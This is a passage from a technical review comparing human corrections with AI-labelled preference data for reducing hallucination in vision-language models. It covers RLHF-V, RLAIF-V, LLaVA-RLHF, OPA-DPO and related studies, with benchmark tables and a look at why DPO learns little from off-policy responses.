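One partial remedy is to compare each model with its own base. The RLAIF-V table has no row for Muffin, RLHF-V's base model, but the RLHF-V paper gives Muffin's hallucination rate on Object HalBench as 50.5%. RLHF-V therefore cut its base model's rate by 76%, compared with 81% and 77% for the two RLAIF-V models and 33% for Silkie. By this measure, the human corrections and RLAIF-V's feedback did about equally well, and the large gap is between the AI feedback used for RLAIF-V and that used for Silkie.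 These reductions still include the effects of everything else that changed between the base model and the finished one.

### RLHF-V: half of the drop came from another dataset

RLHF-V's training also included VQAv2, a large collection of questions about images with short answers written by people. Yu and colleagues reasoned that training on text from the web and from GPT-4 had led models to hallucinate, and that accurate human answers could counteract this. They also tested a version trained on VQAv2 without the corrections.

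The table shows human ratings from MHumanEval. The last two rows separate the 96 questions from MMHal-Bench from the 50 image descriptions. The figures for the descriptions are calculated by subtraction, and the last column converts the percentages to numbers of responses.

| Responses with a hallucination | Muffin | With VQAv2 only | Full RLHF-V | VQAv2's part of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
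| Any kind | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% | 14 of 28 responses |
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% | None |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% | None |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 13 of 17 |
| Any kind, questions only | 68.8% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 10 of 16 |
| Any kind, descriptions only | 86% | 78% | 62% | 4 of 12 |

This experiment supports crediting the corrections with only half of the drop, and with about a quarter of it for errors about numbers, although the label "Human" in the RLAIF-V table suggests that human feedback caused the whole drop.

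The corrections deserve full credit for the improvement on objects and positions. The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate reported in the RLHF-V abstract is the reduction in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The reduction for all kinds of error is 26%. Object HalBench also counts only invented objects, so the corrections probably deserve most of the credit for RLHF-V's low rate there, although the paper gives no Object HalBench score for the VQAv2-only version.

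Training on VQAv2 helped more with the questions, which resemble those in VQAv2, while training on the corrections helped more with the long descriptions.

The even split for all errors is uncertain. Each half is 14 of 146 responses, and its 95% interval just includes zero when the ratings are treated as separate samples. The drop in object errors after the corrections, from 50 responses to 32, is clearer.

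Yu and colleagues also did not test Muffin with the corrections only. They tested it with neither kind of training, with VQAv2 only, and with both. If VQAv2 and the corrections fix some of the same errors, the corrections alone might have produced more than half of the drop.

Training on VQAv2 did not necessarily give RLHF-V an unfair advantage over the models trained on AI feedback. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat score 80.0% and 79.5% on VQAv2, about the same as RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues note that most models need specific training to give the short answers VQAv2 requires, so these two had probably already had it. With VQAv2 but no human corrections, Muffin hallucinated in 65.1% of its responses, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. From these similar starting points, the human corrections lowered the rate by about 10 points and RLAIF-V's feedback lowered it by about 23. Separating out the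 effect of VQAv2 therefore makes AI feedback look better, though the comparison still doesn't match RLAIF-V's rounds or larger dataset.

Supervised data can also undo a reduction in hallucination. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions written by GPT-4V. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly higher than Muffin's. They suggest that the descriptions included details the model could not detect in the images, which trained it to guess.

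### LLaVA-RLHF: new instruction data came first

Before using any human preferences, Sun and colleagues added 83,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k to LLaVA's supervised training data. Their experiments on the 7B model include preference training without the extra data, a run that is missing for RLHF-V.

| Training of the 7B model | Extra data | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench average |
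|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | No | 76.0% | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B reward model | No | 78.2% | 1.4 |
| Supervised only | Yes | 82.7% | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B reward model | Yes | 82.7% | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 13B reward model | Yes | 82.7% | 1.8 |
| The same with captions and penalties | Yes | 81.5% | 2.1 |

The human preferences raised F1 on POPE by 2.2 points without the extra data but added nothing when it was included. The measured benefit of human feedback therefore depends on the training that comes before it, and the same could be true of RLHF-V.

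The extra data also reduced the share of POPE's questions that the 7B model answered yes to, from 77.3% to 47.1%. Part of the gain in F1 probably comes from this drop, which one would expect after training on 83,000 yes/no questions.

On MMHal-Bench, only the version with captions and penalties scored higher than the supervised model trained on the extra data. The last 0.3 points therefore came from the captions, the penalties and the crowdworkers' choices together.

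Hallucination rates show even less benefit from the preferences. For the 13B model, the new supervised training lowered the rate on MMHal-Bench from 84% to 55%, and reinforcement learning did not lower it further. The questions target the original 13B model's mistakes, so the drop looks larger than it would on other questions.

Human feedback hardly changed LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rates, so its high rates in the RLAIF-V table mostly reflect the supervised version of the model. The table has no row for that version, so a reader cannot see this and may take the high rates as evidence against human feedback.

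### RLAIF-V: four rounds and a 34B labeller

RLAIF-V's advantages came from its preference training, which used four rounds of new responses and labels. LLaVA-RLHF also generated new responses during PPO, but its reward model still relied on the original 10,000 human choices.

A DPO experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests how much the rounds mattered. They trained the same base model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, on one fixed set of RLAIF-V pairs and reached 21.7% on Object HalBench. RLAIF-V 7B reached 10.5% after four rounds. If the main table had used the 21.7% result, AI feedback would have trailed RLHF-V by 9.5 points instead of leading by 1.7.

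That is only a rough estimate of what the rounds contributed, because the released pairs may differ from those used in the four rounds and each team used its own training code.

The choice of labeller mattered about as much. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT 34B with OmniLMM 12B as the labeller for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Human agreement with the resulting pairs fell from 96.7% to 90.0%, and the tuned model's hallucination rate rose by about 12 points, from 20.6% to 33.0%. Any result for "AI feedback" therefore needs to be reported with the name of the labeller.

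Learning from a labeller five times its size can't fully explain RLAIF-V 7B's results, because it ended up slightly better than that labeller on Object HalBench (10.5% against 12.6%) and clearly better on MHumanEval (44.5% against 53.4%). RLAIF-V 12B had no larger model to learn from, and it improved by nearly as much in relative terms, although it started from a much stronger base.

People could also label four rounds of new responses. Sun and colleagues considered collecting fresh human feedback this way but thought it too costly. At the $0.30 they paid per judgement, 32,000 judgements would cost about $9,600. Many laboratories could afford that, but they would also have to wait for the annotators after every round.

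### What can such a table answer?

The best defence of the RLAIF-V table is that it shows the effect of the whole package, which is what matters to someone choosing a finished model. Repeated rounds of labelling are also part of the case for AI feedback, because a labeller model works quickly and a team can collect new labels whenever the model it is training changes. Giving both sides one round would make the experiment cleaner, but it would leave out one of the main practical reasons for using a labeller model.

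This defence holds for some questions. The table can show which finished model invented the fewest objects when one team ran the test (RLAIF-V 12B, with 4.5%). It can also show that a result is possible, since that takes only one example. In 2024 it was an open question whether feedback from open models could produce a model as reliable as those trained on human feedback. RLAIF-V 7B showed that it could for invented objects, by matching RLHF-V with a smaller language model.

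The defence doesn't hold for a team that wants to improve its own model, because that team can copy the feedback but not the rest of the package. When Yu and colleagues applied RLHF-V's data and method to LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only a relative 5.9%, compared with 26% for Muffin. A team could be disappointed if it chose human corrections because of RLHF-V's score or AI feedback because of RLAIF-V's.

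The two papers contain one closer comparison, which is not in the table. The RLHF-V team also used its method to build the public version of OmniLMM, so Yu and colleagues started RLAIF-V from a version without that training. On Object HalBench, 10.9% of the object mentions from the version without it were invented, compared with 4.5% for the public version and 2.9% for RLAIF-V 12B. Both kinds of feedback removed more than half of the errors, and they differed by far less than most of the gaps in the main table. The amount of data and the number of rounds still differed.

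### Do newer papers still copy baselines?

*DAMA*, from February 2025, takes the scores for competing methods in its main results table from the RLAIF-V paper and one other paper. The table mixes 7B and 13B models built on different bases and, like the RLAIF-V table, has no column for the base model. The Object HalBench results for LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V are the same as in the RLAIF-V table, but expressed as the share of responses without a hallucination.

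Two models in this table are called RLHF-V. The 13B model has a hallucination rate of 51.0% on MMHal-Bench, and the 7B model has a rate of 60.4%. A reader could use either figure to judge how well human corrections work.

Copying scores from earlier papers can also put results from different scales side by side. On LLaVA Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored by GPT-4, the *DAMA* table lists LLaVA-RLHF at 95.6 and the untuned LLaVA-1.5 13B at 66.1. The 95.6 matches the figure Sun and colleagues published in 2023, and in their table the original LLaVA 13B scored 84.9. LLaVA-1.5 is unlikely to be 19 points worse than its predecessor, so the two papers probably used different judges or different versions of the test. If so, most of LLaVA-RLHF's apparent 29-point lead is an artefact of the copying.

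None of this undermines the main finding of *DAMA*, which is about the loss function. Lu and colleagues varied $\beta$ according to how easy the two responses in each pair were to tell apart and how the model was responding to training. They ran the base model, ordinary DPO and their own method themselves, with the same pairs and judge. For the 7B model, their method lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 21.7% to 9.1%. The copied rows affect only the further claim that the method beats its competitors.

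One paper cannot show how common copying still is. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also centres on a matched comparison. It trains three base models on the same 180,000 pairs, using ordinary DPO and a variant that gives more weight to difficult pairs. The rejected responses in those pairs come from weakening the image or inserting errors, so this is corrupted-response data. Both papers hold the preference data fixed and change the loss, but measuring the labeller effect requires the reverse.

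## What happens when one model is trained on each kind of feedback?

In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues tuned the same base model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, with the same loss, DPO, separately on three kinds of data: human corrections from RLHF-V, GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback, and POVID's answers with added errors. The human corrections gave the best scores for avoiding hallucination in open-ended answers, but they also made the model less helpful and more likely to leave objects out of its captions.

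### 5,000 pairs from each source

The public datasets differ greatly in size, so Amirloo and colleagues trained on each in full and then on 5,000 random examples from each. They scored MMHal-Bench twice, once with the usual text-only judge and once with GPT-4o, which also received the image. They measured helpfulness with LLaVA Bench.

| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench, text-only judge | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA Bench | Object recall |
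|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V, all 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.15 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 66.7 |
| POVID, all 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 73.5 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |

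With the full datasets, POVID has the highest score on the original MMHal-Bench, just ahead of RLHF-V. With 5,000 examples each, POVID drops to 2.93, no better than the untuned model, and RLHF-V leads with 3.25. Zhou and colleagues, who made POVID, also found it best on this benchmark in a comparison on LLaVA-1.5, but did not equalise the dataset sizes.

Size matters for VLFeedback too. Going from 5,000 examples to 80,000 raises helpfulness by more than 7 points and lowers POPE by 4.5.

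At equal sizes, the human corrections score best on MMHal-Bench, GPT-4V's ratings on helpfulness, and POVID's corrupted responses on POPE and object recall. The human corrections' lead is the least certain of these. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a gap of 0.35 points could be due to chance, and every score is the best from a search over training settings. The human corrections beat VLFeedback at both sizes and with both judges, but these comparisons all use the same 96 questions. POVID's leads over RLHF-V of 3.8 points on POPE and 7 points in recall are harder to dismiss.

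These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labeller, because the three datasets also differ in the images, the prompts, the form of the feedback and the models that wrote the responses.

### People, or corrections?

A further experiment suggests that people may not be the reason the corrections did well. Amirloo and colleagues kept VLFeedback's preferred responses but replaced the rejected ones with copies of the preferred responses to which GPT-4 had added plausible errors. With 5,000 such pairs, the image-judged MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.00 to 3.33, nearly the same as the 3.35 for human corrections. The LLaVA Bench score rose to 86.7, almost 15 points above that of the model trained on human corrections, and recall stayed at the untuned model's level.

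In both RLHF-V's pairs and these new ones, the two responses share most of their text and differ in a few specific errors. That may matter more than whether a person or a model did the editing.

But the result depends on the choice of prompts. When Amirloo and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts the base model had already seen in supervised training, the score was only 2.96. Training in the first experiment also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, from 43.9 to 38.0. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections lowered it similarly, to 39.7.

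They then tested whether the quality of the preferred responses mattered. On the familiar prompts, they trained one model with preferred responses from GPT-4V and another with preferred responses from LLaVA-1.5, which is weaker than the model they were tuning. The stronger model's responses evidently brought no advantage. The two trained models scored 3.02 and 3.01 on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained with LLaVA-1.5's responses did slightly better on LLaVA Bench (88.6 against 86.8).

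### The same images and prompts with new responses

In another experiment, Amirloo and colleagues kept RLHF-V's images and prompts but discarded the human corrections. The model generated new responses as it trained, and the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B picked the better one in each pair. They also tried a mixture in which about half of the training pairs were RLHF-V's original human-corrected ones.

| Training on RLHF-V's images and prompts | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
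|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.71 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| Human corrections | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| 34B model ranks new responses | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
| Mixture | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

Replacing the human corrections with AI rankings hardly changed the hallucination score (3.26 and 3.27), but helpfulness rose by 9 points and recall by almost 4. These gains only returned the model to its untuned levels. AI ranking reduced hallucination without the losses in helpfulness and recall that came with the human corrections.

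This comparison is much closer than any in the RLAIF-V results table, but it still changes several things at once. A model replaced people as the labeller, rankings replaced corrections as the feedback, and the responses came from the model being trained instead of several older models. The pairs were also updated as the model changed.

The prompts seem to have a large effect. When the same 34B model ranked new responses to POVID's prompts, the MMHal-Bench score was 2.94, compared with 3.27 on RLHF-V's prompts. This 0.33 gap is about as large as the one between human corrections and GPT-4V's ratings in the equal-sized comparison, so RLHF-V's lead there could come from its images and prompts. Both gaps are subject to the same noise.

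The quality of the labeller also matters. Training the 7B model on its own rankings of its responses to POVID's prompts gave a score of 2.72, no better than the untuned model's.

Amirloo and colleagues also checked how often the two ranking models agreed with the published labels. On a held-out set of RLHF-V pairs, the 34B model chose the human-corrected response 93.9% of the time, and the 7B model 81.9%. If the 34B model relabelled the whole dataset, it would reverse roughly 6% of the labels. Training one model on the human labels and another on the 34B model's labels would directly test how much the labeller matters when it only chooses between existing responses. The effect might not be small, even with such high agreement. When the RLAIF-V team switched to a weaker labeller, human agreement with the pairs fell by only 7 points, but the tuned model's hallucination rate rose by 12.

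### Reward models that fail on each other's data

If a reward model could learn what a hallucination is from any of the three datasets, a model trained on one should do reasonably well on the others. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how often each scored the preferred response higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
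|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

The reward model trained on human corrections gets 88% of POVID's pairs wrong, far worse than guessing. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise editing. The edited response is the preferred one in RLHF-V but the rejected one in POVID, so a reward model that favours responses that look edited will do well on RLHF-V and badly on POVID.

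The conflict probably comes from shortcuts that the reward models learned from the text, rather than from real disagreement among the labellers about what makes a good response. Without having trained on any of the three datasets, the 34B model agreed with 93.9% of RLHF-V's labels, 98.6% of POVID's and 90.9% of VLFeedback's, which suggests that the labels are largely compatible.

Training on POVID and RLHF-V together removes the easy shortcut. A reward model based on LLaVA-1.6-7B and trained on both scored 97% on POVID and 68% on RLHF-V, but still only 63% on VLFeedback. DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same preference pairs and could pick up the same shortcuts.

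Amirloo and colleagues also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. With the one trained on POVID, the tuned model's responses collapsed during training. The one trained on VLFeedback was stable, and they used it for PPO on POVID's images and prompts. The resulting model scored 87.5 on POPE and 80.2 on LLaVA Bench, compared with 81.8 and 90.6 for a model trained directly on all of VLFeedback with DPO. The preferences came from GPT-4V in both cases, but the POPE score rose with PPO and fell with DPO. The algorithms differ, but Amirloo and colleagues saw the same kind of shift when they varied the prompts in the ranking experiment.

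### Human corrections on a model that did not make the mistakes

A comparison in the RLAIF-V paper seems to favour AI feedback much more strongly. Yu and colleagues first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V's human corrections. Then they used the same instructions but had LLaVA-1.5-7B write the responses and LLaVA-NeXT 34B check their claims. In a third version, they used the human-corrected responses as the preferred ones and kept LLaVA-1.5-7B's own responses as the rejected ones.

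| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| Corrected by people | From other models | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| From LLaVA-1.5-7B, chosen by AI feedback | From LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Corrected by people | From LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The Object HalBench hallucination rate is 18.4 points lower with AI feedback than with human corrections. Most of that gap comes from using LLaVA's own responses as the preferred responses, which lowered the rate from 25.7% to 10.1%, as the last row shows. Using them as the rejected responses made little difference (28.5% versus 25.7%, which could be chance).

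Yu and colleagues suggest that the model did worse because the human-corrected responses brought in superficial patterns, which DPO learned along with the content. When LLaVA's own response is paired with a corrected response from another model, style is the easiest difference to learn. Poor judgement by the annotators is an unlikely explanation, since Yu and colleagues write that the corrected responses were of higher quality and made the preferences more accurate.

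LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote none of the original responses in the public RLHF-V dataset. Muffin wrote 38.7% of them, the first LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest. The annotators therefore corrected mistakes that LLaVA-1.5-7B may not make. Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in MMHal-Bench scores. Across eight types of question, LLaVA-1.5's scores had almost no correlation with Muffin's (−0.09) or the first LLaVA's (−0.08). Eight points are too few to show much, since the 95% interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.75 to 0.66.

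The comparison varied both the labeller and the model that wrote the responses. The AI labeller judged responses from the model under training, while people corrected responses from other models. To separate the two effects, people would have to rank or correct LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses. Both kinds of feedback used the same instructions, but the number of pairs may have differed because RLAIF-V's method can keep two pairs for each instruction. The comparison also doesn't report object recall, so some of the drop to 10.1% may come from the model naming fewer objects.

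In a second comparison from the same paper, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on equal amounts of AI-labelled data from VLFeedback and from their own method. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 37.9% with VLFeedback and 20.6% with their method. This 17.3-point gap is almost as large as the one between human corrections and AI feedback. VLFeedback's responses came from a pool of 12 models, so the source of the responses could explain part of this gap too.

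Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections nearly halved its hallucination rate. Yu and colleagues found that training on both the corrections and RLAIF-V's pairs reduced hallucination more than training on RLAIF-V's pairs alone.

### Why DPO learns little from unfamiliar responses

Responses that the model under training would be unlikely to write are called *off-policy*. The DPO loss itself helps explain why they teach little. In the notation used earlier, $\rho(y)$ is how much likelier response $y$ has become since training began. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

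$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad m=\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l).$$

The bracketed term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly each pair affects the model. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The margin depends only on how much the probabilities have changed, not on whether the preferred response has become likely enough for the model to write it.

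Suppose a preferred response contains 20 words that the model would almost never choose, each with a probability of 0.1%. One is the correct number of dogs, and the other 19 are only unfamiliar phrasing. If training triples the probability of all 20 words and leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged, the whole preferred response becomes $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) times more likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin $m$ is $0.1\times20\times\ln 3\approx2.2$, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The pair now has little influence on training, but each of the 20 words still has a probability of only 0.3%. With greedy decoding, the model will still give the wrong number of dogs.

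Now suppose the model wrote both responses and they differ only in the number. The model gives "three" a probability of 50% and the correct "two" 40%. After training swaps these probabilities, greedy decoding produces the right answer, but $\sigma(-m)$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

Unfamiliar phrasing does less harm when it appears in both responses, because its contributions to the margin largely cancel. In an experiment by Amirloo and colleagues, each rejected response was a corrupted copy of the preferred one, which may be why they saw no difference between using preferred responses from GPT-4V and from LLaVA-1.5.

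Two papers put the argument more strongly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO could never teach a response that the reference model gave zero probability, because the Kullback–Leibler penalty would be infinite. Real models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the practical problem is a weak signal. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero for such responses because $\rho(y_w)$ divides by a number close to zero. But the numerator is just as small when training starts, so the ratio is 1 however unlikely the response is.

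DPO can also improve a model by making its mistakes less likely. This works only if the rejected responses contain mistakes that the model makes, and even then, lowering the probability of a wrong word does not ensure that the right word replaces it.

### Making corrections familiar first

Supervised training does not have the same weakness, since its loss depends on the probability of a response and stays high until the response is likely. Yang and colleagues used this in a method called OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), which has four steps:

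1. The model responds to a set of images and prompts.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. It also sees a reference answer.
3. Supervised training on the corrected responses and reference answers makes them likelier.
4. DPO starts from the resulting model, which also becomes the reference model.

They used 4,800 examples from the RLAIF-V dataset. The DPO loss has extra terms that make the model use the image and stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely. The table gives the share of descriptions with an invented object after each step alone and after both. The last column, calculated from the others, is the rate to expect if each step removed the same proportion of hallucinations with or without the other.

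| Base model and test | Untuned | Supervised only | DPO only | Both | Expected from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | 55.7% | 28.0% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Object HalBench | 51.0% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, AMBER | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 18.5% |

Adding the supervised step to DPO roughly halves the hallucination rate. For the 7B model, the drop can't come from naming fewer objects, since AMBER coverage was 48.0% with DPO alone and 47.9% with both steps.

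Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs on-policy data. The last column supports a weaker claim. Each step reduces hallucination on its own, so a model that goes through both should do better even if familiarity has no effect on DPO. The combined result is no better than expected in the first row, but it is 3.5 to 5.7 points better than expected in the other three, so the supervised step does seem to make DPO more effective.

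DPO alone also worked better than the theory might suggest, more than halving the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Yang and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to 200 heavily revised responses and saw almost no change after DPO alone. The improvement presumably came from suppressing the model's own errors rather than learning GPT-4V's corrections.

The finished models are also more cautious. The 7B model's AMBER coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, and its accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. The published precision implies that its yes rate dropped from about 45% to 36%.

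GPT-4V gave its feedback here as corrections, as RLHF-V's annotators did. Corrections can therefore do as well as rankings on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, RLAIF-V's finished 7B model had a hallucination rate of 16.0% on Object HalBench. People could also write corrections for the same responses, since none of the four steps requires a model to write them.

### Swapping only the preferred responses

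Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one round with reference answers as the preferred responses, which left its hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 48.7%. For the second round, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a classifier based on Qwen2-VL-7B estimated how likely each one was to contain a hallucination. The response with the lowest estimate became the preferred one, and the response with the highest became the rejected one. The researchers skipped prompts where all five responses were good or all five were bad.

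They then repeated the second round with a single change and used reference answers from the source datasets as the preferred responses.

| Preferred responses in the second round | Object HalBench, per response | Object HalBench, per mention | MMHal-Bench average | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 13.7% | 3.5% | 2.86 | 34% |
| Reference answers | 24.3% | 7.2% | 2.40 | 48% |

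The prompts, rejected responses and loss were the same, so the 10.7-point difference on Object HalBench comes from the preferred responses. The reference answers had the advantage of being supposed to be free of hallucinations, whereas the model's own responses only had to pass the classifier.

The paper also offers a proof that off-policy training doesn't remove the hallucination a model is most likely to produce. It shows that after a single training step, the hallucinated word is still more likely than correct alternatives. As stated, the result excludes the correct word in the training example, which is the word training is meant to promote, so the proof is weaker evidence than the experiment.

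This study and OPA-DPO used only AI feedback, and in both, LLaVA-1.5-7B did about 10 points worse on Object HalBench when trained on unfamiliar preferred responses. In the RLAIF-V paper, the same base model did 18.4 points worse on that benchmark with human corrections than with AI feedback. If unfamiliar responses had a similar effect there, who wrote the preferred responses would explain more than half of that gap. The rest could come from the labeller, the form of the feedback or the amount of data. This estimate is rough because each team used its own prompts and training code.

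One result suggests that a model doesn't have to learn from its own responses. Yu and colleagues, the RLAIF-V team, trained four models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, on pairs of responses that another model, OmniLMM, had written and judged. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. Because OmniLMM wrote both responses in each pair, its style would mostly have cancelled out. Its mistakes may also have been more relevant to LLaVA-1.5 than those in RLHF-V. Across the eight question types of MMHal-Bench, OmniLMM's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with LLaVA-1.5's. It may be enough for both responses to come from the same model, if the trained model makes similar mistakes.

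### Newer base models

If a dataset works best for models similar to those that generated it, datasets from 2023 and 2024 should have less effect on newer models. In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B on several of these datasets with the same DPO settings. Their tests included HallusionBench, which uses sets of related images and questions to detect answers based on expectation or visual illusion.

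| Data for Qwen2-VL-7B | Labeller | POPE | MMHal-Bench | HallusionBench | MM-Vet | LLaVA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2 | 3.6 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 |
| RLHF-V | People | 86.4 | 3.5 | 50.2 | 60.4 | 76.6 |
| RLAIF-V | Open models | 86.5 | 3.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | 84.7 | 3.6 | 52.2 | 60.6 | 81.4 |

On the hallucination tests, Qwen2-VL scored nearly the same whether it was trained on RLHF-V, trained on RLAIF-V, or left untuned. Qwen2-VL generated neither dataset's responses, so RLAIF-V's pairs had lost the advantage of being on-policy. But Wang and colleagues did not test long captions, where RLAIF-V's lead had been largest. That omission matters because their LLaVA-1.5-7B models also scored within a point of each other on POPE (84.6 with RLHF-V and 85.4 with RLAIF-V), although the two datasets had led to very different rates of invented objects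 in the RLAIF-V paper's experiments.

VLFeedback again traded POPE for helpfulness. It lowered POPE by 1.5 points on Qwen2-VL-7B and by 10 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Wang and colleagues also made 89,000 pairs of their own, mainly with Qwen2-VL-7B, and checked each response against a reference answer. Training on these pairs raised Qwen2-VL's POPE score to 87.2 and its HallusionBench score to 54.3, the best result on both tests. The same data made LLaVA-1.5-7B worse until the researchers removed all samples with responses longer than 150 words. They suspect that the older model could not detect the details that the long responses described.

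Zhang and colleagues compared RLHF-V's human corrections with pairs of responses that each model generated for itself from RLHF-V's prompts. No person or model judged the responses. In one type of pair, the model wrote the preferred response from the image plus a close-up of its important region, and the rejected response from the image with that region partly erased. In the other type, the model wrote the rejected response from a noisy copy of the image. The figures show the share of AMBER captions that contain an invented object.

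| Base model | Untuned | Human corrections | Self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0% | 29.3% | 24.9% |

The human corrections had no measurable effect on either Qwen2.5-VL model in this test. The self-generated pairs helped the 7B version by about 4 points, close to the smallest difference that 1,004 captions can reliably show, and helped the 3B version little. Part of the self-generated pairs' advantage may come from the loss function, since Zhang and colleagues used standard DPO for the human corrections but added new terms for their own pairs. The size of the gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists a rate of 29.3% for the same method.

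One comparison trained the same base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on human data and on AI data with the same algorithm, a variant of DPO called V-DPO. The hallucination rate on AMBER's captions was 27.3% after training on RLHF-V's human corrections and 30.5% after training on a set of AI-made pairs. On MMHal-Bench the order was reversed, with 56% for the human data and 53% for the AI data. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.
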